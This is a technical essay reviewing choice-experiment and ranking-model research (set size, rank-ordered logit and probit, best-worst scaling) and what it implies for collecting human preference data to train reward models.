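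The relative weights people put on attributes seem to be more stable than the noise. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on willingness to pay. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, varied the same five features in an environmental survey. All five affected the error variance, but allowing for this did not significantly change willingness to pay. However, Chung and colleagues found that the numbers of options and questions could change willingness to pay, and Bliemer and Rose cite a study by Hensher in which extra options changed it by different amounts for different attributes. Rose, Hensher and colleagues (2009) combined data from Sydney, Santiago and Taichung and found that the effects on average willingness to pay differed between countries. A developer with raters in several countries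 therefore can't assume that a format that works in one will work in the others.

In one of the larger comparisons, Weng and colleagues randomly assigned 1,827 residents of New South Wales to three versions of a survey about restoring a wetland. Each of the eight questions offered the current situation plus one, two or three restoration plans, depending on the version. The fitted coefficients differed between versions, but willingness to pay for full restoration did not differ significantly. Of those who saw one plan per question, 12% said it was hard to pick an option, compared with 17% of those who saw two and 16% of those who saw three.

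People chose the current situation in 47% of questions with one plan, 28% with two and 37% with three. The rise from 28% to 37% would violate regularity if the plans were equally attractive in both versions, but they may not have been. However, when people saw three plans, they were more likely to choose the current situation if the options differed on more attributes, which suggests that some chose it to avoid a complicated comparison. Raters whose interface has a "tie" or "skip" button could do the same.

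Fatigue had a similar effect. In all three versions, people became more likely to choose the current situation as they worked through the survey. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to drop out as the number of questions and attributes rose, and in designs with five options.

Large sets can look better than they are if the less consistent raters drop out. Burton and Rigby (2012) provide some evidence for this in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*. They let respondents choose between sets of three, four and six options, and 30% chose six. Respondents whose earlier answers had the lowest error variance were the most likely to choose six. So if developers let raters choose their own format, or compare only the raters who finish, they may attribute consistency to the format when it comes from the raters. The result also suggests giving larger sets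 to raters who have already answered consistently.

### When efficient questions are harder

Raters can also become less consistent when the number of options stays the same, because statistically efficient designs tend to ask harder questions. A design is statistically efficient if it would give precise estimates from few answers at a constant scale. Such designs tend to avoid questions with an obvious winner, since the answers reveal little. If one pizza is cheaper, faster and tastier than the other, the choice is easy but uninformative. If one is cheaper and the other is faster and tastier, the choice shows how people trade price against speed and taste, but they have to think harder to make it.

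Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested whether this extra thinking has a cost. They ran 44 experiments on two kinds of product, pizzas and holidays, and varied the number of attributes and how much the options differed on them. The more efficient the design, the less consistent the answers. This held whatever the number of attributes, and it remained statistically significant when they allowed for differences in taste between people. (Readers of the press release, *Too many choices can spoil the research* (2008), might conclude that the problem was too many options, but the researchers did not vary the number of options.)

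Information is proportional to the square of the scale, so the effect of less consistent answers depends on how far the scale drops. A design that would be 50% more informative at an unchanged scale loses that advantage if the scale drops to 82% of its original value, and one that would be twice as informative loses it at 71%. The same calculation applies to the close contests that Lee and colleagues' rule selects.

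Conlon and colleagues also found that people chose more accurately when one product was clearly better overall and when its quality was even across attributes. The first effect is partly built into the measure, because at any fixed scale people pick the best option more often when its lead is larger. The second is more relevant to text. Raters may find it harder to compare a correct but rambling response with a concise one that leaves out a step than to compare a uniformly good response with a uniformly mediocre one.

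The number of options is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. In the survey behind *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, people rated how hard they found each choice. The usual measures of complexity did not fully explain their ratings, which also depended on how close the options were in utility and on people's cognitive limits.

### Whether more options invite strategic answers

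People may also deliberately pick something other than their favourite. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, worked out how a rational person would answer survey questions, including those that could influence policy. Suppose a government asks residents whether it should restore a wetland fully, halfway or not at all. A resident who wants full restoration, but expects few others to vote for it, may choose the halfway plan to stop "not at all" from winning. If the question offers only one plan and no restoration, the resident no longer has this motive, because voting against their preference can only make the outcome they dislike more likely.

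The argument assumes that people care about the outcome and believe their answers affect it. It also applies only to a single question. According to *Strategic response to a sequence of discrete choice questions*, one binary choice between the current situation and an alternative is the only format feasible in field studies that can make answering truthfully everyone's dominant strategy (the best choice whatever others do). In a longer series, people may gain by misrepresenting their preferences.

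Economists can check whether people do this by using induced values. They pay each participant a known amount for each possible outcome, so they know which option the participant should prefer. Katherine Silz Carson (not the Richard Carson who wrote with Groves), Chilton and colleagues ran such a test in *Do Choice Experiments Generate Reliable Willingness to Pay Estimates?*. Participants voted in groups of nine, and each member was paid their own assigned amount for the winning option.

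| Format | Participants | Votes for an option other than the most profitable |
|---|---|---|
| One question, two options | 72 | 7% |
| One question, three options | 72 | 8% |
| Six questions, two options each | 36 | 4% |
| Nine questions, three options each | 36 | 11% |

Only the difference between the last two rows is statistically significant at the 5% level. When people answered just one question, adding a third option made almost no difference. The share of untruthful votes stayed about the same from the first question to the last, so fatigue doesn't seem to explain them.

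In the format with nine questions, 92% of the untruthful votes went to the second-best option. Carson and colleagues see this as a sign of strategic voting, but ordinary errors would also go mostly to the second-best option. In one question, the options were worth $14, $10 and $3, and 17% voted for the $10 option and nobody for the $3 one. A logit with a scale of 0.4 per dollar predicts similar vote shares of 82%, 17% and 1%.

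Errors alone don't explain the answers to some of the other questions well. Participants should make fewer errors when errors cost them more, yet 14% voted for $10 when they could have voted for $19, while only 11% voted for $17 when $19 was available. But there were only 36 participants, so the difference is one person (five versus four).

A second experiment gave 270 students 12 questions with three options each, and 55% of them never voted against their own interest. When students voted for their second-best option, the third option was among the worst three of the nine possible options 65% of the time. Carson and colleagues acknowledge that errors could produce a similar pattern, if people quickly rule out a bad option and then struggle to choose between the other two. They prefer the strategic explanation because the students who disliked most of the alternatives, and so had the most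 to fear from other people's votes, were the least truthful. In the most common type of design, 93% of votes were truthful, compared with 87% when the options in each question were closely matched in value. Ordinary errors would also have this effect, and it is another drawback of using closely matched options.

Collins and Vossler (2009), in *Incentive compatibility tests of choice experiment value elicitation questions*, also found that few choices went against the induced values, though more did with three options than with two. Strategic answers are therefore a modest problem even in settings that reward them.

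Paid raters have less reason to answer strategically. A developer fits one reward model to many raters' answers on many prompts, so a rater who names the second-best response to block the worst will not noticeably change what the language model later does. Most raters also have little at stake in the result. Exceptions include someone with strong views on abortion who is rating answers about it, or a user who wants a favourite company's model to win. Pairwise comparisons would not remove the motive in these cases, because each rater answers many comparisons.

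A rater paid a fixed amount per question gains by finishing quickly, and can save more time by skimming four responses than two. If the employer checks raters against each other, a rater may report the response that others are likely to choose. Offering money for better answers may not help much. *Are choice experiments reliable?* (2014) reports an induced-value experiment in which people often failed to choose the option that paid most, with little evidence that monetary incentives made them more likely to choose it.

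### From table rows to long texts

In most of these surveys, people compare options in a table. Four travel options with five attributes fill 20 cells, and a respondent can read along one row to find the cheapest. Four model responses of 300 words each take five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. They have no rows to compare, so a rater who reaches the fourth response has to remember the first or reread it. The rater also has six possible comparisons to make, instead of the one in a pairwise task.

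Bliemer and Rose recommend two or three options for generic products, perhaps four if there are few attributes, and usually two if there are many. Long responses can differ in accuracy, completeness, structure, tone and much else, so by this rule raters should usually see only two. If attributes add more noise than options do, as they did in the Chilean study, raters' answers about long responses may already be noisy when they compare only two. That doesn't mean their answers would be much noisier with four.

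People also read large sets differently. Bliemer and Rose describe an eye-tracking study by Meißner and colleagues in which people took in more information when there were more options, but also ignored more of it. When the number of options rose from two to five, they changed their search strategy almost immediately. Skipping a cell in a travel survey means missing one attribute, but a rater who stops halfway through a response may miss the error that makes it wrong, and will tend to favour responses that start well. That would change the fitted utilities as well as add noise, and a heteroscedastic logit with shared utilities would not correct the change.

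Raters, however, have the actual response in front of them, whereas survey respondents have to imagine a commute or a restored wetland. Raters can also reject some responses quickly. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject an answer that opens with "Sydney" without reading on, so a set with two bad responses may take little longer than a pair.

Surveys whose options are messages are closer to a rater's work. *Discrete choice experiments* (Reynolds, Popova and colleagues, 2025), a guide for communication researchers, describes a study of messages designed to persuade smokers to quit. The messages varied in topic, whether they used facts or a personal story, and whether they included an image, a call to action or contact details, which gave 64 possible versions. Participants named the most and least helpful message in each set. These messages are still much shorter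 than many model responses.

None of the set-size experiments above used raters of model responses, so a developer can't rely on them for the time per question, the rate of fatigue or the agreement between raters. To measure these, a developer could randomly assign raters to see the same responses in pairs or in fours, record how long each question takes, and fit one set of utilities with a separate scale for each format. Tracking fatigue by words read would be fairer than tracking it by questions answered, since 50 questions with four responses involve as much reading as 100 pairs.

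Raw agreement between raters would be misleading in such a test because it can fall when more options are shown, even if raters are just as consistent. If one response has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, two raters at scale 1 agree 61% of the time when they choose from two responses and 32% of the time when they choose from four. A developer might wrongly blame this drop on tired raters.

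## Whether the lower places in a ranking can be trusted

If raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of four equally good responses gives as much information as 3.8 pairwise comparisons, and 61% of it comes from the second and third choices. The model assumes that these later choices reflect the same utilities as the first, at the same scale. Survey researchers who tested this assumption usually found that it failed, and for about thirty years they mostly concluded that people rank less carefully below the top. Later work showed that rankings from perfectly careful people can fail the same test if their errors do not have a Gumbel distribution.

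### Comparing first, second and third choices

The test relies on the fact that Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices. Suppose raters have ranked the four pasta replies. The researcher fits separate multinomial logits to their first choices from all four replies, their second choices from the remaining three, and their third choices from the last two. If the model is right, the three sets of coefficients differ only by sampling error. If the coefficients all shrink by the same factor from one fit to the next, that suggests a lower scale, as in comparisons between question formats. Uneven changes need another explanation.

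Researchers can also fit all the places together with a heteroscedastic logit that gives each place its own scale, set to 1 for the first place. Plackett-Luce is the special case in which every scale is 1. Some studies use a cruder method: they fit the ordinary model to the first place only, then to the top two places, then the top three, and check whether the coefficients shrink towards zero.

Chapman and Staelin described a trade-off in 1982. Using more places from each ranking reduced the sampling variance, but the lower places were more likely to contain noise. They recommended testing whether the coefficients were equal across places and using only the top places that passed.

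Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight mobile phones. As they used more of each ranking, the coefficients shrank, and they concluded that people had taken more care over the top places. They introduced the place-specific scale to allow for this. They thought there was no general rule for how many places to keep, because the number depended on the products and the length of the list. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi later found significant differences between places even with four alternatives, so a short list can have the same problem.

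### How careful raters can fail the test

Yan and Yoo challenged the usual interpretation in a 2014 paper, *The Seeming Unreliability of Rank-Ordered Data as a Consequence of Model Misspecification*. According to *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, by Nair, Bhat and colleagues, Yan and Yoo showed analytically and by simulation that coefficients can shrink even if the true error distribution differs only slightly from the Gumbel.

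Suppose that responses A and B are equally good and C is worse, so that B beats C in 73% of pair questions. Each rater draws a utility for every response and ranks the responses from highest to lowest, without any carelessness. In the rankings where A came first, neither B nor C drew a utility above A's, so cases where B or C drew a very high utility are mostly missing.

With Gumbel errors, this selection makes no difference, because B's chance of having a higher draw than C does not depend on how high the larger of the two draws is. B therefore still beats C 73% of the time.

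With normal errors, the higher the winning draw between B and C, the more likely it is to be B's. Leaving out the highest draws therefore removes a larger proportion of B's wins than of C's, and B's share drops to 69%. A logit fit converts 73% to a utility gap of 1 and 69% to 0.79. The same fit to first places gives 1.18, because normal errors make a bad response less likely to win a larger set by luck. The second-place coefficient is therefore two thirds of the first-place one, even though every rater was equally careful throughout.

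The same 69% would appear if the errors were Gumbel and 19% of raters chose second place at random. Second places alone therefore can't show whether raters were careless or the assumed error distribution was wrong.

The next table shows how far the fitted scale would drop if perfectly careful raters ranked four almost equally good responses. The last row reverses the Gumbel distribution, so that large errors usually lower a response's utility. Something like this could happen with text if raters occasionally notice a mistake that ruins a response for them.

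| True error distribution | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Gumbel upside down | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

A drop in fitted scale is also not the same as a loss of information. With normal errors, a ranking of four still gives as much information as 3.6 pair questions, even with fitted scales of 0.70 and 0.53.

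Nair, Astroza and colleagues (2017) explain Yan and Yoo's result differently in *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach*. They write that the options left at the lower places tend to have similar utilities, which pushes the coefficients towards zero in any model that splits rankings into choices. Similar utilities alone would not do this, so the explanation has to involve the shape of the errors. If the errors are Gumbel, similar utilities make the estimates less precise, but the coefficients still converge on the right values.

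### Rankings with normal errors

The rank-ordered probit replaces the Gumbel errors with normal ones. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is then the probability that A's utility exceeds B's, B's exceeds C's and C's exceeds D's. This probability doesn't split into a product of separate choice probabilities, so computing it requires a three-dimensional normal integral, or a seven-dimensional one for eight options. Nair, Bhat and colleagues think this computation is why researchers have rarely used the model, and say that newer approximations have made it practical.

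They first compared the probit with the logit in simulations. For each of four error distributions (normal, Gumbel, uniform and logistic), they generated 50 datasets of 500 rankings of eight options, and fitted both models to the top place, the top two places and so on. With Gumbel errors, the logit was stable as more places were included, while the probit coefficients grew. With the other three distributions, the logit coefficients shrank and the logit became worse at predicting first choices in new data. The probit coefficients shrank much less.

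They then fitted two sets of real rankings. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms, such as the PlayStation and the PC. In the other, 903 respondents in a survey of Hong Kong's minibus operators ranked four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range and other attributes. The table shows the log-likelihoods, where a value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Data | Model | Same scale at every place | Separate scale for each place |
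|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming platforms | Logit | −517.4 | −513.1 |
| Gaming platforms | Probit | −507.3 | −506.4 |
| Buses | Logit | −2,489.5 | −2,419.9 |
| Buses | Probit | −2,416.7 | −2,402.5 |

In both cases the plain probit fitted better than the logit with separate scales, even though that logit has more parameters. For the gaming platforms, adding separate scales to the probit barely improved its fit (p = 0.76). Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence that the shrinkage came from using the wrong model and not from unreliable rankings. That seems too confident, because the probit's estimated scales still fell towards the lower places, and a sample of 91 students could easily be too small to detect a real drop.

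In the bus survey, which was about ten times as large, the drop remained statistically significant with normal errors. Separate scales improved the log-likelihood by 70 in the logit and by 14 in the probit, so changing the error distribution removed most of the problem but not all. Nair and colleagues accept that reliability may have fallen somewhat at the lower places. But errors with a long lower tail would also produce a drop in a model that assumes normal errors, so the remaining drop doesn't prove carelessness.

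### Raters who can rank only part of the list

A scale for each place treats all raters alike. It may be more realistic to assume that some people can rank the whole list while others know their favourite and guess the rest. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, build this into the model. They assign each person an unobserved ability k, the number of places that person can fill according to their preferences. Someone with an ability of 1 chooses the best of the four pasta replies by the logit formula and then puts the other three in random order, so each of the six possible orders has a probability of one sixth. For J options, the probability of a ranking is

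P(ranking) = Σ p(k) × (the first k logit choices) / (J − k)!,

where p(k) is the share of people with ability k. The researcher estimates these shares together with the utilities.

*Customers' ranking inabilities in optimizing customer journeys* (Milanović, 2017), a thesis supervised by Fok, applied the model to the same 91 students. The model put 43% of them in the group that could rank all six platforms and 23% in the group that could not rank at all, so that even their first choice was random. The coefficient for the effect of owning a platform on its utility was 1.78 using only first choices, 0.96 using full rankings with the ordinary logit, and 1.72 using full rankings with the ability model.

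This looks like a successful correction, but assuming the wrong error distribution could account for much of the gap between the two coefficients. With six almost equally good options and normal errors, even people who ranked carefully would produce a full-ranking coefficient about 68% as large as the first-choice one. The students' full-ranking coefficient was 54% as large, and with so few students, the difference between 54% and 68% is within sampling error.

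Both explanations fit better than the ordinary logit. Normal errors improve the log-likelihood by 10 with no extra parameters, while the ability groups improve it by about 18 with five. The ability groups do better on the Akaike criterion, and normal errors do better on the Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. Both explanations may be partly true, and these 91 rankings are too few to show how much each contributes.

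The gain in precision was also modest. In an earlier version of the paper, van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007) report a clear gain over using first choices alone when some people can rank. But for the students' ownership coefficient, the standard error fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. The ordinary logit had a standard error of 0.19, but its estimate may be badly biased.

Milanović also surveyed 122 people in 2017, this time with the smartphone among the platforms. The model classified 32% of them as unable to rank at all. The smartphone's baseline coefficient was 1.05 when estimated from first choices and −0.41 when estimated from full rankings. A lower scale shrinks a coefficient without changing its sign, so a uniform increase in noise can't by itself explain the difference.

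One possibility is that raters disagreed with each other. Suppose half of them always rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A. A fit to first places gives B the lowest utility because nobody puts it first, while a fit to second places gives B the highest because everybody puts it second. The test then fails badly even though no rater made an error. When raters disagree, the ability model may also misclassify someone with unusual but firm preferences as someone who ranks at random.

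It is hard to tell which raters can rank well. When Milanović used students' weekly hours of gaming to predict their ability, each student's most likely group had an average probability of only 0.44. A developer who wanted full rankings only from capable raters would need a better predictor, such as raters' answers to repeated questions.

### Giving up on everything below first place

Some researchers respond to a failed test by discarding the lower places. In *Sometimes needs change minds*, Bonoli, Fossati and colleagues (2022) asked people in Switzerland to rank six kinds of government aid for small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, from payments that never had to be repaid to no aid at all. The 1,535 respondents in one round of the survey and 1,498 in another had to rank every option, without ties. The researchers had wanted to use the rank-ordered logit, but they found that preferences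 were not stable over the ranking, so they kept only each person's first choice.

Keeping only the first choices is safe, but it loses a lot of information. If the six options were equally popular and people ranked them carefully, the first choice would contain 23% of the information in the full ranking, so dropping the other places would be like reducing the first round from 1,535 respondents to about 360.

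Disagreement among respondents may also have contributed to the failed test. For the smallest firms, about a quarter of respondents gave first place to the payment that did not have to be repaid, yet its most common position was next to last. The apparent utility of an option this divisive can differ from one place in the ranking to another, even if everyone ranks carefully. First choices alone would not show how many people ranked it near the bottom.

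### What a developer can do with rankings

A developer can run the same test on a reward model, using its scores in place of coefficients. After training, the developer freezes the scores, takes rankings for prompts that were not in the training data, and fits one number for each place that multiplies all the score gaps. With rankings of four, multipliers of about 0.70 for second place and 0.53 for third would not be evidence of carelessness, because careful raters with normally distributed errors would produce them. Including response length in each fit also helps. If length counts for more at the lower places, raters may be using it as a shortcut, and rescaling won't correct for that.

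Pair questions can test the lower places in a ranking without assuming a particular error distribution. In any random utility model with stable utilities, the share of full rankings that put B above C equals the share of pair questions in which raters choose B over C. The developer can randomly assign some raters to rank all four responses and others to compare only B and C. If B's lead is smaller in the rankings, either the raters took less care when ranking or the other responses changed how they judged B and C.

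This test needs a lot of data. In the example where 19% of raters toss a coin for second place, B's overall share would fall only from 73% to 71%, because carelessness matters only when A comes first. The difference would be clearer for pairs of responses that rarely take first place.

If the lower places are noisier, the developer can train with a separate scale for each place, so that the lower places affect the scores less. In the simulations by Nair and colleagues, separate scales stopped the coefficients from shrinking under all four error distributions, although the estimates varied more between datasets. On the two real datasets, separate scales made the logit better at predicting first choices but worse at predicting last ones. A developer who uses the reward model mainly to filter out bad responses should check the effect on last places before adopting separate scales.

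Another option is to train on the top places only. With four equally good responses, the first two places keep 74% of the information and the first place alone keeps 39%. Standard software can handle rankings that stop partway. Stata, for example, treats the unranked options as worse than the ranked ones without assuming that people are indifferent between them. A developer who plans to use only the first two places shouldn't ask raters to rank the rest.

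Splitting complete rankings into pairs protects against a wrong assumption about the error distribution, but not against careless raters. Since B ranks above C exactly when its utility is higher, the implied pairs have the same win rates as real pair questions, whatever the distribution of the errors. A Bradley-Terry fit to them therefore converges on the same scores as a fit to pair questions about the same responses. In the three-response example with normal errors, it gives a gap of 1, whereas the full Plackett-Luce likelihood gives 0.95. With rankings of four and Gumbel errors, splitting reduces precision by 6%, which follows from the variance formula of Zhu and colleagues.

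Yan and Yoo (2017), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, go further and assume no particular error distribution. Their estimator finds the utilities that correctly order as many of the implied pairs as possible. It requires only that the option with the higher systematic utility ranks above the other more often than below it. Besides improving precision, complete rankings let the method work under a wider range of error distributions than first choices alone. However, its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, which is slower than the square-root rate of maximum likelihood. A smoothed version comes close to the square-root rate under additional assumptions.

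## Best-worst scaling

In a best-worst question, the rater picks only the best and worst items from a list. People usually find this easy, but as Mühlbacher and colleagues note, they rank the middle of a long list unreliably. Jordan Louviere developed best-worst scaling around 1990, originally as a replacement for rating scales.

### Three kinds of best-worst question

Researchers use the name "best-worst scaling" for three different tasks. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, distinguish them by what the respondent compares. The examples below apply each task to the pasta replies.

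| Kind | What the question shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object case | Several whole items, with no list of attributes | "Which of these four replies is best, and which is worst?" |
| Profile case | One item, described by its level on each attribute | "This reply is short, gives no reason and sounds friendly. Which of these features is best, and which is worst?" |
| Multi-profile case | Several whole items, each with its own level on every attribute | The same question as in the object case, about four replies that differ by design in length, reasons and tone |

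Ordinary model responses fit the object case. If a developer writes the responses so that they vary systematically, the task becomes the multi-profile case, although it looks the same to the rater. The profile case doesn't fit, because in it the rater never compares one response with another. A rater could name the friendly tone as a response's best feature and still prefer every other response.

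Health researchers nevertheless use the profile case more than the other two, so much of the evidence about best-worst questions comes from a task that a reward modeller would not set. They also often use the object case to compare abstract criteria, which in reward modelling would be like asking whether accuracy, brevity or friendliness matters most. Mühlbacher and colleagues object that this lacks discriminating power, because the criteria have no levels and the answers therefore don't show how much brevity a rater would give up for a given gain in accuracy. This objection doesn't apply when the objects are actual responses.

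### From answers to scores

The simplest way to turn the answers into numbers is to count:

score(i) = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

The score runs from −1, for an item always chosen as the worst, to 1, for an item always chosen as the best. Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have utilities of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and raters first choose the best by the logit formula and then choose the worst of the other three. The expected scores are 0.38, 0.12, −0.12 and −0.39, which are almost evenly spaced, like the utilities.

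The score also depends on the other responses in the set. A response with a utility of 0 would score about 0.39 against three responses with a utility of −1, and about −0.40 against three with a utility of 1. When researchers score words or sentences, they can put each item into several random sets to even out these differences. Raters compare model responses only with other responses to the same prompt, so a good response to a prompt with many good responses will score lower than an equally good response to a prompt with many bad ones. A developer should therefore train the reward model on the probability of the raters' choices instead of on the counts.

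This requires a formula for the probability that a rater names i as the best and j as the worst. The sequential model multiplies two logit choices:

P(i, j) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(k)) × exp(−V(j)) / Σ′ exp(−V(k)).

The first sum runs over the whole choice set and the second leaves out i. The other common model, called maxdiff, treats each possible combination of a best and a worst response as a single option:

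P(i, j) = exp(V(i) − V(j)) / Σ exp(V(k) − V(l)).

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses, so a set of four has 12 pairs. The wider the utility gap between two responses, the more likely the rater is to name them as the best and the worst.

In the example with A, B, C and D, the sequential model gives A a 0.455 chance of being chosen as best. D then has a 0.506 chance of being chosen as worst of the remaining three, so the probability of both is 0.23. Under maxdiff, the utility gap between A and D is 1.5, and exp(1.5) is 4.48. The 12 terms, one for each possible best-worst pair, add up to 17.64, so the probability of choosing A as best and D as worst is 4.48/17.64, or 0.25.

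The two probabilities are close, but the models put utilities on different scales. If raters follow the sequential model and the responses are nearly equal in quality, a maxdiff fit makes every utility gap about 17% too small. The mismatch is larger for pair questions. With two responses, the sequential model reduces to Bradley-Terry, while maxdiff gives σ(2(V(A) − V(B))). If V(A) exceeds V(B) by 1, A wins 88% of the time under maxdiff and 73% under Bradley-Terry. A developer who combines best-worst answers with pairwise comparisons should therefore use the sequential model or give the maxdiff part its own scale.

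Maxdiff seems an implausible description of how people choose, because few raters would consider 12 combinations. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice* (Whitty, Walker and colleagues, 2014), 24 adults said what they were thinking as they answered profile-case questions about which health technologies deserve public funding. Half of them generally paused, named the most important feature and then named the least important. Nobody compared combinations, and Whitty and colleagues conclude that maxdiff is not the best psychological model to base an analysis on.

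However, a rater can follow the maxdiff formula without considering any combinations. Suppose the rater chooses the best by the logit formula, chooses the worst from the whole set by the same formula with the signs reversed, and starts again if both choices are the same. Each answer then has exactly its maxdiff probability. Someone who thought this way would also talk about the best and then the worst, so what raters say while thinking aloud can't rule out the maxdiff model. The question also suggested this order by asking for the most important feature first.

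### Best-worst questions compared with ratings

Most of the evidence for best-worst questions about text comes from comparisons with rating scales. In the main experiment, from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases with a negation, a modal verb such as "might", or an adverb of degree such as "very".

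Workers judged every term in both formats. In the rating format, 20 workers placed each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4, and the term's score was its average rating. In the best-worst format, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. There were twice as many sets as terms, each term appeared in eight sets, and ten workers answered each set. Each format therefore produced about 64,000 answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad converted the best-worst answers to scores by counting. In both formats, they removed workers who got more than 30% of the check questions wrong.

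They measured reliability by splitting each format's answers at random into two halves, scoring all the terms separately from each half, and correlating the two sets of ranks. The average correlation over 100 random splits is the split-half reliability. It was 0.98 for best-worst questions and 0.95 for ratings, a statistically significant difference. The gap was wider with fewer answers. To reach 0.95, each half needed ten ratings per term but only about three best-worst answers.

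The difference was also larger for complicated phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the split-half reliability was 0.79 with best-worst questions and 0.17 with ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also asked workers to rate 180 terms a second time, minutes to days later, and 37% of the ratings changed. They did not run the same test on best-worst answers, so we don't know whether individual workers were more consistent in that format.

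Whether best-worst scaling saves work depends on whether one counts questions or terms read. Three best-worst answers per term require about 9,600 questions, while ten ratings per term require 32,000. But each best-worst question shows four terms, so workers read about 38,500 terms, compared with 32,000 for ratings. This hardly matters for a word like "okay", which is quick to read. With 300-word responses, reading would take most of the time, and best-worst scaling could lose its advantage over ratings.

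The experiment included no pair questions, so its results cannot show whether best-worst questions are more reliable than pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left out pair questions because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, reaching about 5.1 million for 3,207 terms. However, asking a random selection of those pairs is enough.

A high split-half reliability can also come from the choice of items rather than the type of question. The correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. If ratings reach 0.95 on one set of items, they will reach only about 0.83 on items whose true values are half as spread out, even if people judge just as carefully. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's terms ranged from very negative to very positive, whereas several responses from one language model to the same prompt may differ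 only slightly. Split-half reliability also cannot reveal a bias that raters share, because the two halves will agree closely if, for example, everyone favours longer responses.

Later work with longer texts had lower reliability. In *SemEval-2024 Task 1*, Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues (2024) collected best-worst judgements in 14 languages. Annotators chose the most and the least closely related pair of sentences from each set. The split-half reliability ranged from 0.64 for Algerian Arabic to 0.93 for Hindi. Two annotators answered each Algerian question and four answered each Hindi one, which probably explains some of the difference but not all of it, because Afrikaans reached 0.85 with two annotators and Telugu only 0.79 with four.

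In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) question whether the extra reliability is worth its cost. They first ranked Amazon product reviews using repeated rounds of best-worst questions. Each round split every group of reviews into three, so three rounds gave 27 ordered groups. Because annotators had to consider every review again in each round, three rounds cost three times as much as one.

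They then had annotators place 100 of the reviews directly on various scales, with ten judgements per review. A simple slider produced a similar ranking at much lower cost, and Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can use it instead. They also cite a study by Glenn and colleagues in which best-worst annotation took about 4.5 times as long as putting texts into categories. If one best-worst answer is worth 3.3 ratings, as in the experiment with 3,207 terms, but takes 4.5 times as long, ratings are the better use of an annotator's time. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks.

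The reviews were probably an easy case for the slider, because they ranged from one star to five and most differences were large. Han and colleagues also used the slider for 8,000 responses in short dialogues, a task much closer to reward modelling, and the annotators' judgements correlated at only about 0.3. This shows that sliders work poorly for such responses, but not that best-worst questions would work better, because Han and colleagues did not try them on the dialogues.

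In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) compared best-worst questions, pairwise comparisons and ratings, using a language model as the labeller. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to judge how strongly tweets expressed joy, anger, fear or sadness. The average correlation with people's scores was 0.78 for best-worst questions, 0.77 for pairs and at most 0.66 for ratings. The figure for pairs covers only 200 tweets per emotion, because comparing every tweet with every other would have cost too much.

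The human scores in this test had come from best-worst questions. Bagdon and colleagues repeated the comparison of ratings and best-worst questions on news headlines that people had scored with ratings. When the model judged six emotions at once, as the human annotators had, its ratings matched the human scores better than its best-worst answers did for five of them. Agreement therefore depends partly on whether the model and the human annotators used the same format. Developers who use a model to label responses face the same problem when they choose a human benchmark. The experiment can't show how noisy human raters are in any of the formats.

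### Best-worst questions compared with pairs

The direct comparisons with pair questions come from health surveys, and their results differ on which format is easier. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* (Karim, Craig and Groothuis-Oudshoorn, 2022) reports the larger survey, which asked 380 adults in the Netherlands about states of health. Each state was described using the EQ-5D-5L, which has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, for each of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, giving 3,125 possible states.

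Each person answered 25 profile-case best-worst questions, naming the best and worst of the five levels in one state, and 24 pair questions, choosing between a state and a fixed comparator. Among respondents, 31% found the best-worst questions difficult and 38% found the pair questions difficult. When Karim and colleagues asked which were easier, 36% said the best-worst questions, 19% said the pairs and the rest had no preference.

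They fitted a heteroscedastic logit that let the scale differ between pair, best and worst choices. The scale for pair choices was about 37% of the scale for worst choices, while the scale for best choices was about 27% higher than for worst choices. On the face of it, people answered the pair questions much less consistently.

Two features of the survey could account for much of this. The best-worst questions always came before the pairs, so fatigue may have affected the pair answers more. Pair questions also require people to add up five levels for each state, whereas profile-case questions ask them to judge single levels. If each level has an independent error of the same size, the error for a whole state is √5 times as large, and the scale drops to 45% of its value for single levels even if people judge each level just as carefully. In reward modelling, a rater compares whole responses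 in either format, so the scale for pairs need not be any lower than for best-worst questions.

Karim and colleagues also found that the values of the 3,125 states correlated at 0.92 between the two formats, and they suggest that the two tasks might be interchangeable. This correlation overstates how well the formats agree, because all 3,125 values are sums drawn from the same 20 numbers, each of which measures the loss from getting one level worse on one attribute. Almost any two sets of such numbers would give mild states higher values than severe ones. The 20 numbers estimated from pairs correlate at only about 0.3 with those estimated from best-worst answers.

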